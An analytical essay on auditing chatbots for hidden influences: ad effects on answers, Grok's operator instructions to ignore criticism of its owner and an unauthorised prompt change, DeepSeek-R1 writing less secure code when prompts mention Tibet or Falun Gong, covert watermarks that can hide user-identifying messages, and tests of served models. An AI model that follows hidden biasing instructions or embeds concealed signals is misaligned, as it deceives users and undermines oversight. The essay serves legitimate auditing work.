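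Accounts from lower-income neighbourhoods saw more ads. Each additional $1,000 of median household income multiplied the odds of seeing an ad by 0.98. Over a difference of $50,000, the factor is 0.98^50, or about 0.36. If an account from a $50,000 neighbourhood saw ads in 3% of its conversations, one from a $100,000 neighbourhood would see them in about 1.1%. The pattern held across racial groups. Race itself had no significant relationship with the number of ads, but the researchers caution that their sample was too small to settle that question. The study also cannot explain the income result, which could come from advertisers' targeting, the content of the conversations or something else in the ad system.

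The income result complicates tests of the independence claim because ads are not shown to users at random. Comparing answers that had an ad below them with answers that had none partly means comparing poorer users with richer ones. If ChatGPT suggests cheaper products to people it takes to be short of money, the answers with ads will contain cheaper products even if no ad influenced them.

Lurie and her colleagues also found that the ads were "clearly separated from the LLM's response text" and usually promoted a company rather than a particular product. Qiu and Mei had reported in May that the major deployed systems all visibly separated ads from answers. These findings support OpenAI's promise to keep ads separate from answers on the screen. But they are not evidence about how the model produced its answers, because a model with a commercial bias in its weights could give biased answers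 even when the ads are clearly labelled.

How often ads appear depends mostly on the prompt. *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses* (Robinson, 2026) reported ads in about 13% of more than 400,000 responses, using data from Evertune, which sells AI marketing software. In a later four-week run, the rate was 72% for prompts with shopping phrases such as "where to buy" or "under $300", according to Evertune's *Some brands are way ahead in ChatGPT advertising*. The Star-Telegram reported that the advertising company Floodlight tried 550 product queries on a free account in May and June and got no ad on 84% of them.

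These rates determine how many answers a randomised opt-out experiment needs, because it has to include the answers without ads. At a rate of 13%, it needs about 59 times as many answers as if every answer carried an ad. At 72%, it needs only about twice as many. Shopper's prompts would therefore require by far the fewest answers to test for a leak, but the result would apply only to shopping.

### Advertisers in the answers above their ads

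The largest published comparison of ads with answers comes from SE Ranking, a vendor of search-marketing tools. On 23 July 2026, the company collected ChatGPT's responses to 50,006 commercial prompts in the United States. Deda (2026), in *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*, reported that 12,974 of the responses carried an ad, always just one and always below the answer. She also checked whether the advertiser appeared in the answer, and compared some results with the company's earlier data on Google's AI Mode.

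| | ChatGPT | Google AI Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with an ad | 25.94% | 29.45% |
| Ads whose advertiser's site was among the answer's cited sources | 3.63% | 11.53% |
| Ads whose exact page was among the cited sources | 0.09% | 1.95% |
| Ads whose advertiser the answer mentioned by name | 4.44% | Not given |

Deda advises companies not to expect ad spending to improve their visibility in the organic answer. The data partly support this. Only 4.44% of the ads, about 576, appeared below an answer that named the advertiser, so at most that many could have put the name there. In the flight-booking experiment, by comparison, 18 of 23 models recommended the sponsor more than half the time. ChatGPT's ads may have other effects, but they do not act on the answers above them like an instruction to promote the advertiser.

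That 4.44% could easily include a smaller effect. Measuring it requires knowing how often the same answers would have mentioned the same companies without the ads. A rate of 2.2% would mean the ads roughly doubled the mentions, 4.44% would mean they had no effect on them, and 6% would mean they reduced them. SE Ranking had no comparison group with ads off, so its data fit all three possibilities. The count also misses any influence that does not involve the advertiser's name.

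The way OpenAI places ads can produce a low overlap by itself. Deda estimated that 14.35% of the ads were off-topic. She measured how similar each ad was in meaning to its prompt, and counted it as off-topic if it matched no better than ads shuffled among random prompts. For example, a prompt about a subscription to the *Star-Ledger*, a newspaper, brought up an ad for a Texas electricity supplier, which a sensible answer would not have mentioned. Companies may also buy ads because ChatGPT seldom mentions them, and since the ad system can use the model's reply, it might show ads more often beside answers that don't mention the advertiser. In those cases the overlap would stay low even if a campaign raised the company's mentions in other answers.

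A high overlap would be just as hard to interpret. Booking.com bought 62.57% of the travel ads in the sample, but an assistant with no information about the ads would also often mention Booking.com to someone looking for a hotel. Both the ad and the mention appear because Booking.com is relevant to the question. AI Mode's higher overlap therefore doesn't show that Google's answers favour advertisers. Google showed ads on about half of the travel prompts and ChatGPT on 15%, and the two systems had different sets of advertisers. Google's overlap may be higher because it matches ads to questions more closely.

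The off-topic ads would make a better starting point, because relevance can't explain why an answer about newspapers would mention an electricity supplier. If replies mentioned the advertiser more often when paired with their actual off-topic ads than with randomly shuffled ads, that would justify a proper experiment. It would not prove that the ads influenced the replies, since a stray word in a reply may have attracted the ad. Deda used the shuffled pairs to judge relevance but not to compare mentions.

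Such an experiment needs ad-free prompts as a check, and SE Ranking's figures also show that prompts about health and politics can't be assumed to be ad-free. ChatGPT showed ads on 28.69% of the healthcare prompts and 28.76% of the news and politics prompts, though many of the news and politics prompts were about newspaper subscriptions rather than political questions. OpenAI had stopped blocking all ads near medical, legal and financial advice in April, Southern reported. The tester therefore has to check during the experiment which prompts are free of ads.

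A chatbot without ads cannot serve as the missing control arm either, because the differences between chatbots are large enough to hide any effect of ads. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, collected 1,536 responses to product queries from ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews. ChatGPT stated a preference in the first person in 79% of the responses that recommended products, and Gemini in 7%. For the same query, the chat interfaces of ChatGPT and Gemini shared on average only 5.4% of the web domains they displayed as sources, and in 76.7% of comparisons they shared none. The recommended products also often changed when the researchers repeated a request to the same chatbot, so collecting each answer only once, as in SE Ranking's study, leaves a lot to chance.

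### Paid content that the provider did not sell

A company can pay to appear in a chatbot's answers without paying the chatbot's provider. Vendors of generative engine optimisation (GEO), the business of making brands more prominent in AI answers, place articles on the web for assistants to find. For *GEOHunter* (2026), researchers ordered two articles about a fictitious company from one such vendor. They recorded which accounts published the articles and used those accounts to trace others in the vendor's network.

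The researchers had to buy articles because a paid placement looks like any other article. They could be certain only that the articles they had ordered were paid for, and had to infer the rest of the network from how the accounts coordinated. A tester who finds a brand in ChatGPT's answers faces the same problem, because even with a full list of the cited pages, the tester may be unable to tell which ones somebody paid for.

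Companies that buy ads are likely to buy other marketing too, which may also affect a chatbot's answers. For example, a mattress company might double its marketing budget in June and spend half of the increase on ChatGPT ads and half on articles. If its ads appear more often by July and ChatGPT also recommends its mattresses more often, the articles may have caused the change in recommendations without any effect from OpenAI's ad system. In an experiment with bought ads, the advertiser should therefore place no articles until the test is over, or place them equally for all its products.

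Ads can also reach a model through the outside tools it uses. *Ads for Agents* (2026) looked for such ads in tools offered through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI assistants to other software. The researchers confirmed 101,363 servers that offer such connections, called 355,460 of their tools with test queries and got a usable result from 214,186. Few of the servers carried ads. The servers' operators had inserted most of the ads, usually as affiliate links, which earn them a commission, or as links that redirect the user. The operators matched the ads to the topic of the query but did not fully disclose them.

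Unlike the ads below ChatGPT's answers, these ads go into the text that the model reads. Any label identifying them as ads is also just text, which the model may leave out of its answer. *Ads for Agents* examines only the server's response, so it doesn't show how many of the ads affect what users read. Researchers testing a provider's promise should switch off outside tools, or at least record which ones the assistant called.

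### The answers that changed before the announcement

Outsiders can rarely see what a provider does, so they may try to infer it from when a model's answers change. In *ChatGPT Changed Their Algorithm 46 Days Before Announcing Ads*, the marketing agency Seer Interactive reports that ChatGPT's answers began to change on about 1 December 2025, before OpenAI announced its plans for ads on 16 January. The agency calls this a "smoking gun". It had 206,412 ChatGPT responses about 43 brands from 14 November to 22 January, and began examining them a week after the announcement.

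The clearest change was in citations, which rose from 5.7 per response in late November to 10.4 from the start of December. Seer also measured visibility, or how often the brands appeared in answers.

| Period | Visibility |
|---|---|
| 14–30 November | 41.3% |
| December | 46.2% |
| 1–15 January | 43.7% |
| The five days before the announcement | 37.3% |
| 16 January, the day of the announcement | 46.0% |
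| Afterwards | 37.3% |

Seer thinks OpenAI first added citations to build credibility for ads, then made unpaid visibility scarce so that companies would want to buy it. ChatGPT had no ads until February, so this interpretation concerns the broadest reading of independence, that having an ad business changes nothing. The interpretation is not absurd, since a company preparing to sell ads may well redesign its product at the same time. Seer also reports that its results are statistically significant, so random variation is an unlikely explanation for the jump in citations.

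However, an ordinary update to the model or its search component could also have nearly doubled the citations. Halliday reported that citations fell and then recovered around the launch of ads, which suggests that such counts swing widely in both directions. Christmas shopping and online gift guides could also make brands more visible in December and less visible again in January.

Seer's sample may also have changed. Seer counts a 31% rise in queries that ask for advice as a sign that ChatGPT was favouring commercial questions. But tracking software usually sends its own queries, so the mix may have changed because clients asked to track different ones. A different mix changes the average visibility even if ChatGPT answers each query as before.

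The scarcity explanation fits the numbers poorly. Visibility was higher in December and the first half of January than in November, and fell below its November level only shortly before the announcement. Seer says that 55.8% of the brands (24 of 43) lost visibility. If a coin toss had decided whether each brand gained or lost visibility, the chance of at least 24 losing it would be more than one in four.

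The 46 days are also less striking than they sound. Of the 70 days in the data, 63 came before the announcement, so a change on a randomly chosen day would have had a 90% chance of preceding it. Seer also chose the date of the change after seeing the data, and had several measures to search for one.

The analysis doesn't compare ChatGPT with any other assistant. Seer could have sent a fixed set of queries to ChatGPT and to several assistants with no plans for ads. A jump in all of them in December would have pointed to the season or the web. If only ChatGPT had jumped, that would have narrowed the cause to OpenAI, but not specifically to its ad business.

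### Comparing countries as the ads arrive

OpenAI's gradual expansion of ads offers a better comparison, because for part of the spring Free users in Canada had ads while those in the UK did not. Ads spread from the US to Canada, Australia and New Zealand after 26 March, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian internet-policy clinic. On 7 May OpenAI announced pilots in the UK, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, and by 11 August it had launched ads in all five.

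A tester can use this gap in a difference-in-differences design. The tester sends the same shopping questions from Free accounts in both countries before and after the Canadian launch, then subtracts the change in the British answers from the change in the Canadian answers. The figures below are invented.

| Answers that name a brand from a fixed list | Before Canada's launch | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
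| Canada, where ads begin | 30% | 34% | +4 points |
| UK, still without ads | 28% | 31% | +3 points |
| Estimated effect of ads | | | +1 point |

In a simple before-and-after comparison, all four points would have looked like an effect of the ads. Three of them also appeared in the UK and probably came from a model update or a change on the web. The two countries started at different levels, but the subtraction removes any constant difference.

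The estimate assumes parallel trends, meaning that without ads, the Canadian figure would have changed by as much as the British one. Nobody can observe this directly, but the tester can check whether the two figures moved together in the months before the launch. They might diverge in the spring because Mother's Day fell on 15 March in the UK and on 10 May in Canada, so questions about gifts would have brought up florists at different times. OpenAI could also release a new shopping feature in only one of the countries.

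The design also assumes that nothing changed in anticipation of the launch. If Canadian shops rewrote their websites in early March to prepare for ads, the "before" figure already includes part of the effect. If Seer's theory is true, the assumption fails everywhere, because OpenAI altered the product in advance.

The comparison also assumes that ads in one country do not affect answers in the other. OpenAI could use what it learns from American ads to train a model that it then releases worldwide. The answers would change equally in Canada and the UK, so the subtraction would remove the effect. The comparison can therefore test whether switching on ads in a country changes the answers there, but not whether the ad business has changed the model.

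A tester should rely on the day when ads first appear on the test accounts, because published launch dates can be unreliable. On 15 June, Robinson listed the UK among the countries with ads, eight weeks before OpenAI's update said that ads had launched there.

When ads reach countries at different times, comparing a new country with one that already has ads can give a misleading estimate of their effect. Suppose ads make brand mentions one point higher than they would otherwise be in the first three months after a launch, and three points higher in the next three. When ads reach Japan, mentions there rise by one point, while in the US, where ads began three months earlier, they rise by another two. Comparing Japan with the US gives an estimated effect of minus one point, even though ads increased mentions in both countries. A standard regression that pools all the countries and months can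 include such comparisons without the analyst noticing. Comparing each new country only with countries that have no ads yet avoids this problem.

Detecting the one-point effect in the table with 80% power takes about 67,000 answers in each of its four cells, if every answer is independent. This is feasible, since marketing firms already collect hundreds of thousands of answers. The number of countries is a tighter limit, because events in a country affect all the accounts there. Three of the eight countries in the second and third waves launched first, and there are 56 ways to choose three out of eight, so a permutation test could not give a p-value below 1/56, or about 0.02. The test also assumes that the launch order was as good as random, but OpenAI chose it for business reasons.

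Comparing Free accounts with paid Plus accounts, which carry no ads, can strengthen the design. The tester can track the gap between Free and Plus answers within each country and see whether it widens when ads arrive. National holidays and local websites affect both plans, so they have little effect on the gap. An update that reaches only one plan would still distort the result unless it arrives in all the countries at once.

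Answers from before a launch can't be collected afterwards, so past launches are useful only to those who kept records at the time. Ads were running in 89 countries by late October, and anyone else can only study launches in the countries that don't have them yet.

### A precedent from the financial press

Like OpenAI, newspapers and magazines have long promised that advertisers do not influence what they publish. *Do Ads Influence Editors?* (2006), by the economists Jonathan Reuter and Eric Zitzewitz, tested whether American publications were more likely to recommend mutual funds from companies that had recently advertised with them. Confounding is a problem here too, because a large and successful fund company buys many ads and would also earn many recommendations from an honest editor.

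Reuter and Zitzewitz could not randomise the ads, so they controlled statistically for each fund's characteristics, its company's total advertising spending, and how often the publication had mentioned the fund before. Controlling for total spending separates companies that advertise heavily everywhere from those that advertise in that particular publication. Controlling for past mentions helps account for the possibility that companies advertise where they already get good coverage.

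After these adjustments, past advertising was still associated with recommendations in three personal finance magazines, but not in two national newspapers. This makes the result more convincing, because if some unmeasured quality of the funds had caused both the ads and the praise, we would expect the same pattern in the newspapers. The contrast isn't conclusive, since newspapers and magazines differ in their readers and in how they choose funds.

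The magazines' recommendations brought the funds more money from investors. Yet the funds that the magazines would probably have picked without the bias later earned similar returns, so readers seem to have lost little. Advertising can therefore influence advice in ways that benefit advertisers while hardly changing its quality.

The same method could work for ChatGPT. For each brand *b* and month *t*, an analyst could estimate

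*M*(*b*, *t*) = *α* + *βA*(*b*, *t* − 1) + *γE*(*b*, *t* − 1) + *δM*(*b*, *t* − 1) + other characteristics of the brand + error.

*M* is the share of relevant answers that mention the brand, *A* is its advertising in ChatGPT and *E* is its advertising elsewhere. A positive *β* would mean brands gain mentions after they advertise in ChatGPT, beyond what their other advertising and earlier mentions would predict. Outsiders don't know what each company spends in ChatGPT, but they can count its ads. Evertune alone recorded more than 230,000 ads from over 3,000 brands in four weeks. Spending on GEO articles would be much harder to measure, and leaving it out could produce a positive *β* without any leak.

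### Direct tests on live products

No published study seems to have tested the independence claim on a live chatbot by randomly switching its ads on and off, or by randomly buying ads, and comparing the answers. *Ads for Agents* (November 2026) mentions none in its review of earlier research. It cites an audit by Lurie and her colleagues for the ads that ChatGPT shows. In the experiments it lists on how commercial content sways models, the researchers wrote the ads and prompts themselves.

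SE Ranking unintentionally came close to testing whether buying ads changes ChatGPT's answers. In June it bought 48 ads in ChatGPT, in three campaigns across the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Over about two weeks, people saw them more than 97,000 times and clicked 1,263 times. The company also sells software that tracks which brands ChatGPT mentions, so it could have checked whether its own name came up more often while the ads ran. However, it did not choose the advertised products or the dates at random. Deda reports the views, the clicks and the disappointing number of sign-ups, but not how SE Ranking appeared in ChatGPT's answers.

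## Tests for operator instructions, watermarks and silent model changes

Outsiders have already found influences other than advertising on models' answers. They caught one chatbot following an instruction to ignore criticism of its owner, and they found companies whose copies of a public model behaved differently from the original. In several cases the provider later explained the cause, so the outside evidence can be compared with what had happened.

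### Grok and its owner

In February 2025, a user asked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, about the biggest spreader of disinformation and told it to print all its instructions. Jackson (2025) reported in *Grok AI Blocks Responses Claiming Trump and Musk "Spread Misinformation"* that one of them was to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". A model can invent instructions it doesn't have, so the printout alone would have been weak evidence. But xAI let users see Grok's system prompt, and its co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the change. According to Fortune (2025), he blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and had not asked anyone for confirmation, and said xAI reversed the change once people pointed it out.

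On 14 May 2025, Grok began answering innocuous questions on the social network X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, as described in Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says 'Unauthorized Modification' Made Grok Spout White Genocide*. Ordinary questions almost never lead to this subject, so people noticed the replies without looking for them, and a handful was strong evidence that something in the system had changed. By contrast, a tester who suspects ChatGPT of favouring a brand that it often recommends anyway needs thousands of answers to tell.

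xAI disclosed the cause, which was not apparent from the replies. The company said that someone had modified the prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. IT-Online reported that xAI also promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could review every change.

Published prompts let outsiders test the effects of an instruction by experiment. In July 2025, users accused Grok of a tilt to the right after xAI told it to assume that media viewpoints are biased (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*). Right-leaning replies alone cannot show that this instruction caused them, but anyone with API access to the model could test for an effect by adding the instruction to a random half of their prompts and comparing the answers.

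Grok 4, released that month, showed that publishing a system prompt may not reveal everything that affects a model's answers. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, asked it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Its visible reasoning showed that it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject before answering "Israel". The Decoder (2025) reported that other users saw similar searches on abortion and immigration. The system prompt, which Grok readily repeated, did not mention Musk's views and included an instruction to look for sources representing all sides. When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok gave a long reply despite the one-word limit, with a table of arguments for each side.

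Willison guessed that Grok looked up Musk when asked for its opinion because it could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner. Four days later, xAI gave much the same explanation. It added a line to the prompt telling Grok to rely on independent analysis rather than the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

The search record shows that Musk's posts reached the model, but not that they changed the answer. In another user's run, Grok looked for its own past statements instead and answered "Palestine". With one run of each kind, chance could explain the difference. A tester would have to ask the question many times, with Musk's posts available to the search in some runs and hidden in others.

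### Political words and insecure code

In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike tested whether irrelevant political details affect the code written by DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CrowdStrike ran its own copy of the model, so filters in DeepSeek's app or API could not have affected the results.

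The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and, for each task, changed only the system prompt. The prompt described the model as an assistant that generates code, in most versions for a particular customer, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They tested 121 versions of the prompt, including one without any customer details, and ran every combination of task and version five times, for a total of 30,250 responses per model. A language model then scored the security of the code. In a sample of 85 responses, it agreed with a human reviewer 91% of the time on whether the code was vulnerable.

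Without the extra details, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's responses contained vulnerable code. When the request was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% did. CrowdStrike describes this rise of about eight percentage points as an increase of almost 50%, which is relative to the baseline.

That comparison is not very strong evidence on its own. Each version of the prompt produced 250 responses (50 tasks, five times each), and if the baseline also rests on 250, a simple test gives a p-value of about 0.03. With 120 versions compared with the baseline, about six would reach the 5% threshold by chance. The largest of so many differences is also likely to exaggerate the true effect. The broader pattern is better evidence, because CrowdStrike found significantly less secure code when the prompt mentioned Tibet, the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. Its list of phrases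 adds up to 121 if it combined each place or group with 12 kinds of customer, which would give about 3,000 responses per place or group.

DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of the requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost never did. In some of these cases it wrote a detailed plan in its reasoning and then replied only that it couldn't help. Since no outside filter was running, the refusals must have come from the model's weights.

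The cause of the insecure code is less clear. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and DeepSeek may have trained its models to comply. CrowdStrike thinks the company probably didn't teach the model to write bad code on purpose. It suggests that political training gave the model negative associations with certain names, which then spread to unrelated tasks, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

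The effect might not require political training either. The model could have learned the association from DeepSeek's web data if that text happened to link Tibet with poor code. One of CrowdStrike's observations counts somewhat against this explanation. A smaller model that DeepSeek built from Meta's Llama and trained on R1's responses often showed even stronger biases. This suggests that R1's responses can pass the bias on, although CrowdStrike does not report how the Llama model behaved before that training. A commercial bias could spread in the same way to models that other companies train on a chatbot's answers.

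### How a watermark can leave one answer unchanged

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. The provider creates it with a secret key, and software that has the key can later recognise the text. Marking text for later recognition is a second objective. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) describes a simple scheme that keeps the probability of every possible answer the same, even though the watermark works through the words themselves.

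Suppose a model is about to name a dish, with a 70% chance of writing "pasta" and a 30% chance of writing "curry".

1. The secret key is a list of random numbers between 0 and 1, with one number for each choice in the answer.
2. If the number for this choice is 0.7 or less, the system writes "pasta". Otherwise it writes "curry".
3. A random number between 0 and 1 has a 70% chance of being 0.7 or less. To a user who doesn't know the key, "pasta" is therefore exactly as likely as before.
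4. The system makes every later choice in the same way with the next number, so the whole answer also keeps its original probability.

Someone with the key can recognise the text because its words are correlated with the numbers. If *u* is the number for a choice, the detector adds ln(1/*u*) to a score when the text contains the first option and ln(1/(1 − *u*)) when it contains the second. Text written without the key scores 1 per choice on average. Watermarked text averages 1 + ln 2 · *H*, where *H* is the entropy of the choice in bits, a measure of how unpredictable it is. This is about 1.61 for a choice between options with probabilities of 70% and 30%. Over 100 such choices, watermarked text scores about 161 and other text about 100, with a standard deviation of 10, so the two are easy to tell apart. A choice with only one possible outcome has an entropy of zero and can't carry a watermark.

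The scheme fails when a user repeats a question. If the first number in the key is 0.62, the answer is "pasta" every time. An unwatermarked model would write "pasta" 20 times in a row with a probability of 0.7^20, or about one in 1,250. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) explains that a single output from a distortion-free scheme is indistinguishable from unwatermarked text, but many queries may still reveal the watermark.

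Some schemes use one long key and start at a random position for each answer. The same prompt can then produce only as many different answers as there are starting positions. With *K* positions, the expected number of different answers after *n* requests is

*K* · (1 − (1 − 1/*K*)^*n*).

For 1,000 requests, this gives about 251 different answers if *K* is 256 and about 791 if *K* is 2,048. A model without a watermark would produce 1,000 different answers if the answers were long and varied enough.

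### Google's live comparison

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind watermark that chooses each token by a knockout tournament. With three rounds, the system draws eight candidates from the model's usual probabilities, possibly with repeats. A function of the key and the preceding few tokens gives each candidate a score of 0 or 1. The higher-scoring candidate wins each match, with ties broken at random, and every round uses new scores.

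In the dinner example, both candidates in a match are "pasta" 49% of the time. They differ 42% of the time, and each word wins half of those matches when averaged over all possible keys. "Pasta" therefore wins 49 + 21 = 70% of matches, as before. With three candidates in a match, it would win about 68%. Google can use larger matches to strengthen the watermark, which lowers quality somewhat, but it chose pairs for its chatbot Gemini.

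Before adopting the watermark, Google sent a random fraction of Gemini queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one. Across about 20 million responses, the thumbs-up rate differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rate by 0.02%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and both slightly favoured the watermarked model. In a smaller test with 3,000 questions, people who compared answers side by side had no significant preference either.

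The watermark experiment by Dathathri and colleagues is the kind that would test OpenAI's promise that ads do not affect answers, because the provider randomly switched a second objective on and off in a live product. But the user ratings show whether users were equally satisfied, which is weaker evidence than showing that the answers stayed the same. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that the version they tested somewhat reduces the variety among answers to the same prompt. Ratings are unlikely to reveal this, because a user normally sees only one answer.

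### Watermarks that no feasible test can find

Christ and colleagues also set a stricter standard. They imagine a testing program, *D*, that can put any prompts it likes to two systems and choose each prompt in the light of earlier answers. Either both systems are the original model, or the second one adds a watermark. The watermark is undetectable if, for every *D* that runs in a feasible amount of time,

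|Pr[*D* outputs 1 with Model, Model] − Pr[*D* outputs 1 with Model, Watermarked]| ≤ negl(*λ*).

Here *λ* is a security parameter that sets the key length, and negl(*λ*) is a quantity that shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in *λ*. In practice, *D* can do no better than guess which situation it is in.

This is a computational form of probabilistic noninterference, in which the protected input is the switch that turns the watermark on. Unlike the exact form, it allows differences that nobody could find with a realistic amount of computing. The weaker condition is necessary because, as *SoK* (2024), a survey of watermarking, notes, no watermark can stay hidden from a tester with unlimited computing power.

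To meet the standard, Christ and colleagues had to handle repeated questions. Their system writes the opening of each answer with ordinary randomness until it has made enough unpredictable choices. It then feeds that opening and the key into a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key, and uses those outputs to make the remaining choices. Two answers almost never share such an opening, so the outputs are effectively new each time.

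If a watermark is undetectable, every measure that a computer can feasibly calculate from the answers, including the number of times a brand appears, must stay practically the same. Otherwise, that measure could be used to detect the watermark. An ad system therefore can't use the same cryptography to hide extra recommendations from a tester who counts them.

*Excuse me, sir?* (Zamir, 2024) extended the watermarking method so that an answer can carry any secret message, readable only with the key. A provider could use this to record in each answer who asked the question. No feasible test would then contradict the promise that monitoring does not affect the answers, but if a user pasted an answer into a public forum, the provider could identify that user from it.

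### Looking for watermarks from outside

Commonly used watermarks do not meet the cryptographic standard. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) presents a separate test for each of the three main families of watermarks, and the tests use only prompts and replies.

| Family | How it works | What the test looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Red-Green | Raises the probability of a secret set of words, which depends on the last few words | A preference among four fruits that changes with the words just before the choice |
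| Fixed-Sampling | Takes its random numbers from one long key | Too few different answers to the same prompt |
| Cache-Augmented | Switches the watermark off when the same few words come up again | A choice between two fruits that changes when the system has recently seen the same words |

For the first family, the researchers asked the model to complete sentences such as "I bought" with a random fruit. They varied both the opening of the sentence and a run of digits just before the fruit. A model without a watermark may prefer some fruits, but that preference should not depend much on the digits. If one run of digits makes a certain fruit more likely whatever the opening, the model probably has a watermark.

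In the main experiments, each test gave a positive result only when the model had a watermark of the matching family. Gloaguen and colleagues estimated that the most expensive test cost under $3. The tests are cheap because the researchers knew how the suspected watermarks work and could write prompts that exposed them. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how ads would influence answers, if they do, so a tester has to search more broadly.

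None of the tests found a watermark in GPT-4, Claude 3 or Gemini 1.0 Pro. Gloaguen and colleagues rightly do not conclude that there was none, since a provider could use a new kind of scheme. They also tested the models through APIs, whereas Dathathri and colleagues describe a watermark in the Gemini chatbot, so the negative result for Gemini doesn't show that the chatbot's answers had no watermark.

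### When answers get worse

Large models are expensive to run, so users often suspect that providers quietly serve worse ones when their servers are busy. After weeks of complaints about Claude, Anthropic denied this in a September 2025 report. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, the company said that it never lowers the quality of its models because of high demand, the hour or the load on its servers.

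The users were right that some answers had become worse. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), describes a bug that affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, with a higher percentage affected from 29 August. Another bug affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. The later report describes three bugs in all. According to InfoQ (2025), they arose in the infrastructure, the routing of requests and the software that prepares the model to run on different chips.

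Anthropic's own evaluations had not detected the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read. So even a provider with full access to its system can miss a real drop in quality, and normal benchmark results are weak evidence that users are getting the usual model.

An outsider could test the claim about load by sending the same prompts at randomly chosen hours and comparing the answers from busy and quiet periods. But Anthropic's claim is partly about why quality drops. If heavy traffic sent more requests to a group of servers with a bug, answers would get worse at busy times and the test would detect the drop, although nobody had decided to reduce quality. Anthropic could say its claim was still true, while users would reasonably feel that load had affected their answers.

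A similar dispute followed in 2026 over Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes.

| Change | Dates | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits | Users found the tool less intelligent |
| Deletion of old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Faster restarts | A bug repeated the deletion at every turn, so Claude became forgetful |
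| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Shorter answers | One evaluation fell by 3% |

Anthropic again wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models. However, only the second of the three changes was a bug. The company made the other two deliberately, and in the first it knowingly accepted slightly lower intelligence in its tests in return for speed. It told users about that change in the product. Fortune (2026) reported on the complaints alongside Anthropic's plans for more computing capacity, but outsiders who measured the decline could not have told whether the company wanted to save users' time or its own computing power.

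The instruction to write less had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found the 3% drop only when it used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the system prompt one at a time. It now plans to run a broad suite of tests for every change to that prompt.

### Comparing a served model with the original

Outsiders can download the original weights of an open-weight model, but not those of ChatGPT. Many companies sell access to Meta's Llama models through their own endpoints, the addresses where customers' software sends prompts. Some reduce costs by quantizing the models, which means storing their weights with less precision. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a way to check whether an endpoint's answers have the same distribution as those of the published weights.

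Long answers almost never repeat exactly, so Gao and colleagues use a kernel, a function that scores how similar two answers are. Their kernel counts the positions where two answers have the same character or token. The example below uses whole words.

| Source | Three answers to the same prompt |
|---|---|
| Original model | Make tomato soup; Make lentil soup; Cook tomato soup |
| Company's endpoint | Order tomato pizza; Order frozen pizza; Make frozen pizza |

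The three pairs of answers from the original model match in 2, 2 and 1 positions, an average of 5/3. The endpoint's pairs happen to have the same average. The nine pairs that combine one answer from each source have only four matches in total, an average of 4/9. The test statistic is an estimate of the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which adds the two averages within the sources and subtracts twice the average between them:

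5/3 + 5/3 − 2 × 4/9 = 22/9, or about 2.4.

If both sources had the same distribution, answers from different sources would be as similar as answers from the same source, and the result would be close to zero. A permutation test checks whether 2.4 is unusually high. There are 20 ways to divide the six answers into two labelled groups of three. Only the actual division and the same division with the labels swapped give a value this high, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.1. Six answers are too few to reach the usual 0.05 threshold, even when the two sources look this different.

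A kernel that counts only identical answers works well when few answers are possible. *AgentProv* (2026), a test for companies that serve AI agents, uses such a kernel on the agent's choice of tool from a short list.

In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, Gao and colleagues' test detected typical alterations, including quantization and watermarks, with a median power of 77.4%. In the summer of 2024, they applied it to 31 endpoints from nine companies, for less than $1 per audit. Answers from eleven endpoints differed from those produced by Meta's weights. Only two of the companies had disclosed optimisations that could change the answers. One was Together AI, which Liang co-founded, and all its endpoints passed.

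Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of one Llama model was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 was. Its answers also seemed less varied than the original's. Weights that are cheaper to run might cause that, but so might an error in the setting that controls randomness. The test doesn't distinguish between these causes or show that the answers were worse. On a set of programming tasks, differences in MMD explained only about 39% of the variation in how far accuracy differed.

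*DiFR* (2025) describes a test by Zhu and colleagues that ranks one answer from the endpoint among about 100 from a trusted copy of the model, by the probability the copy assigns to each. If the endpoint runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to take any rank. *DiFR*'s own method uses a random seed shared by the provider and the tester, which lets the tester check an individual answer instead of a distribution but requires the provider's cooperation.

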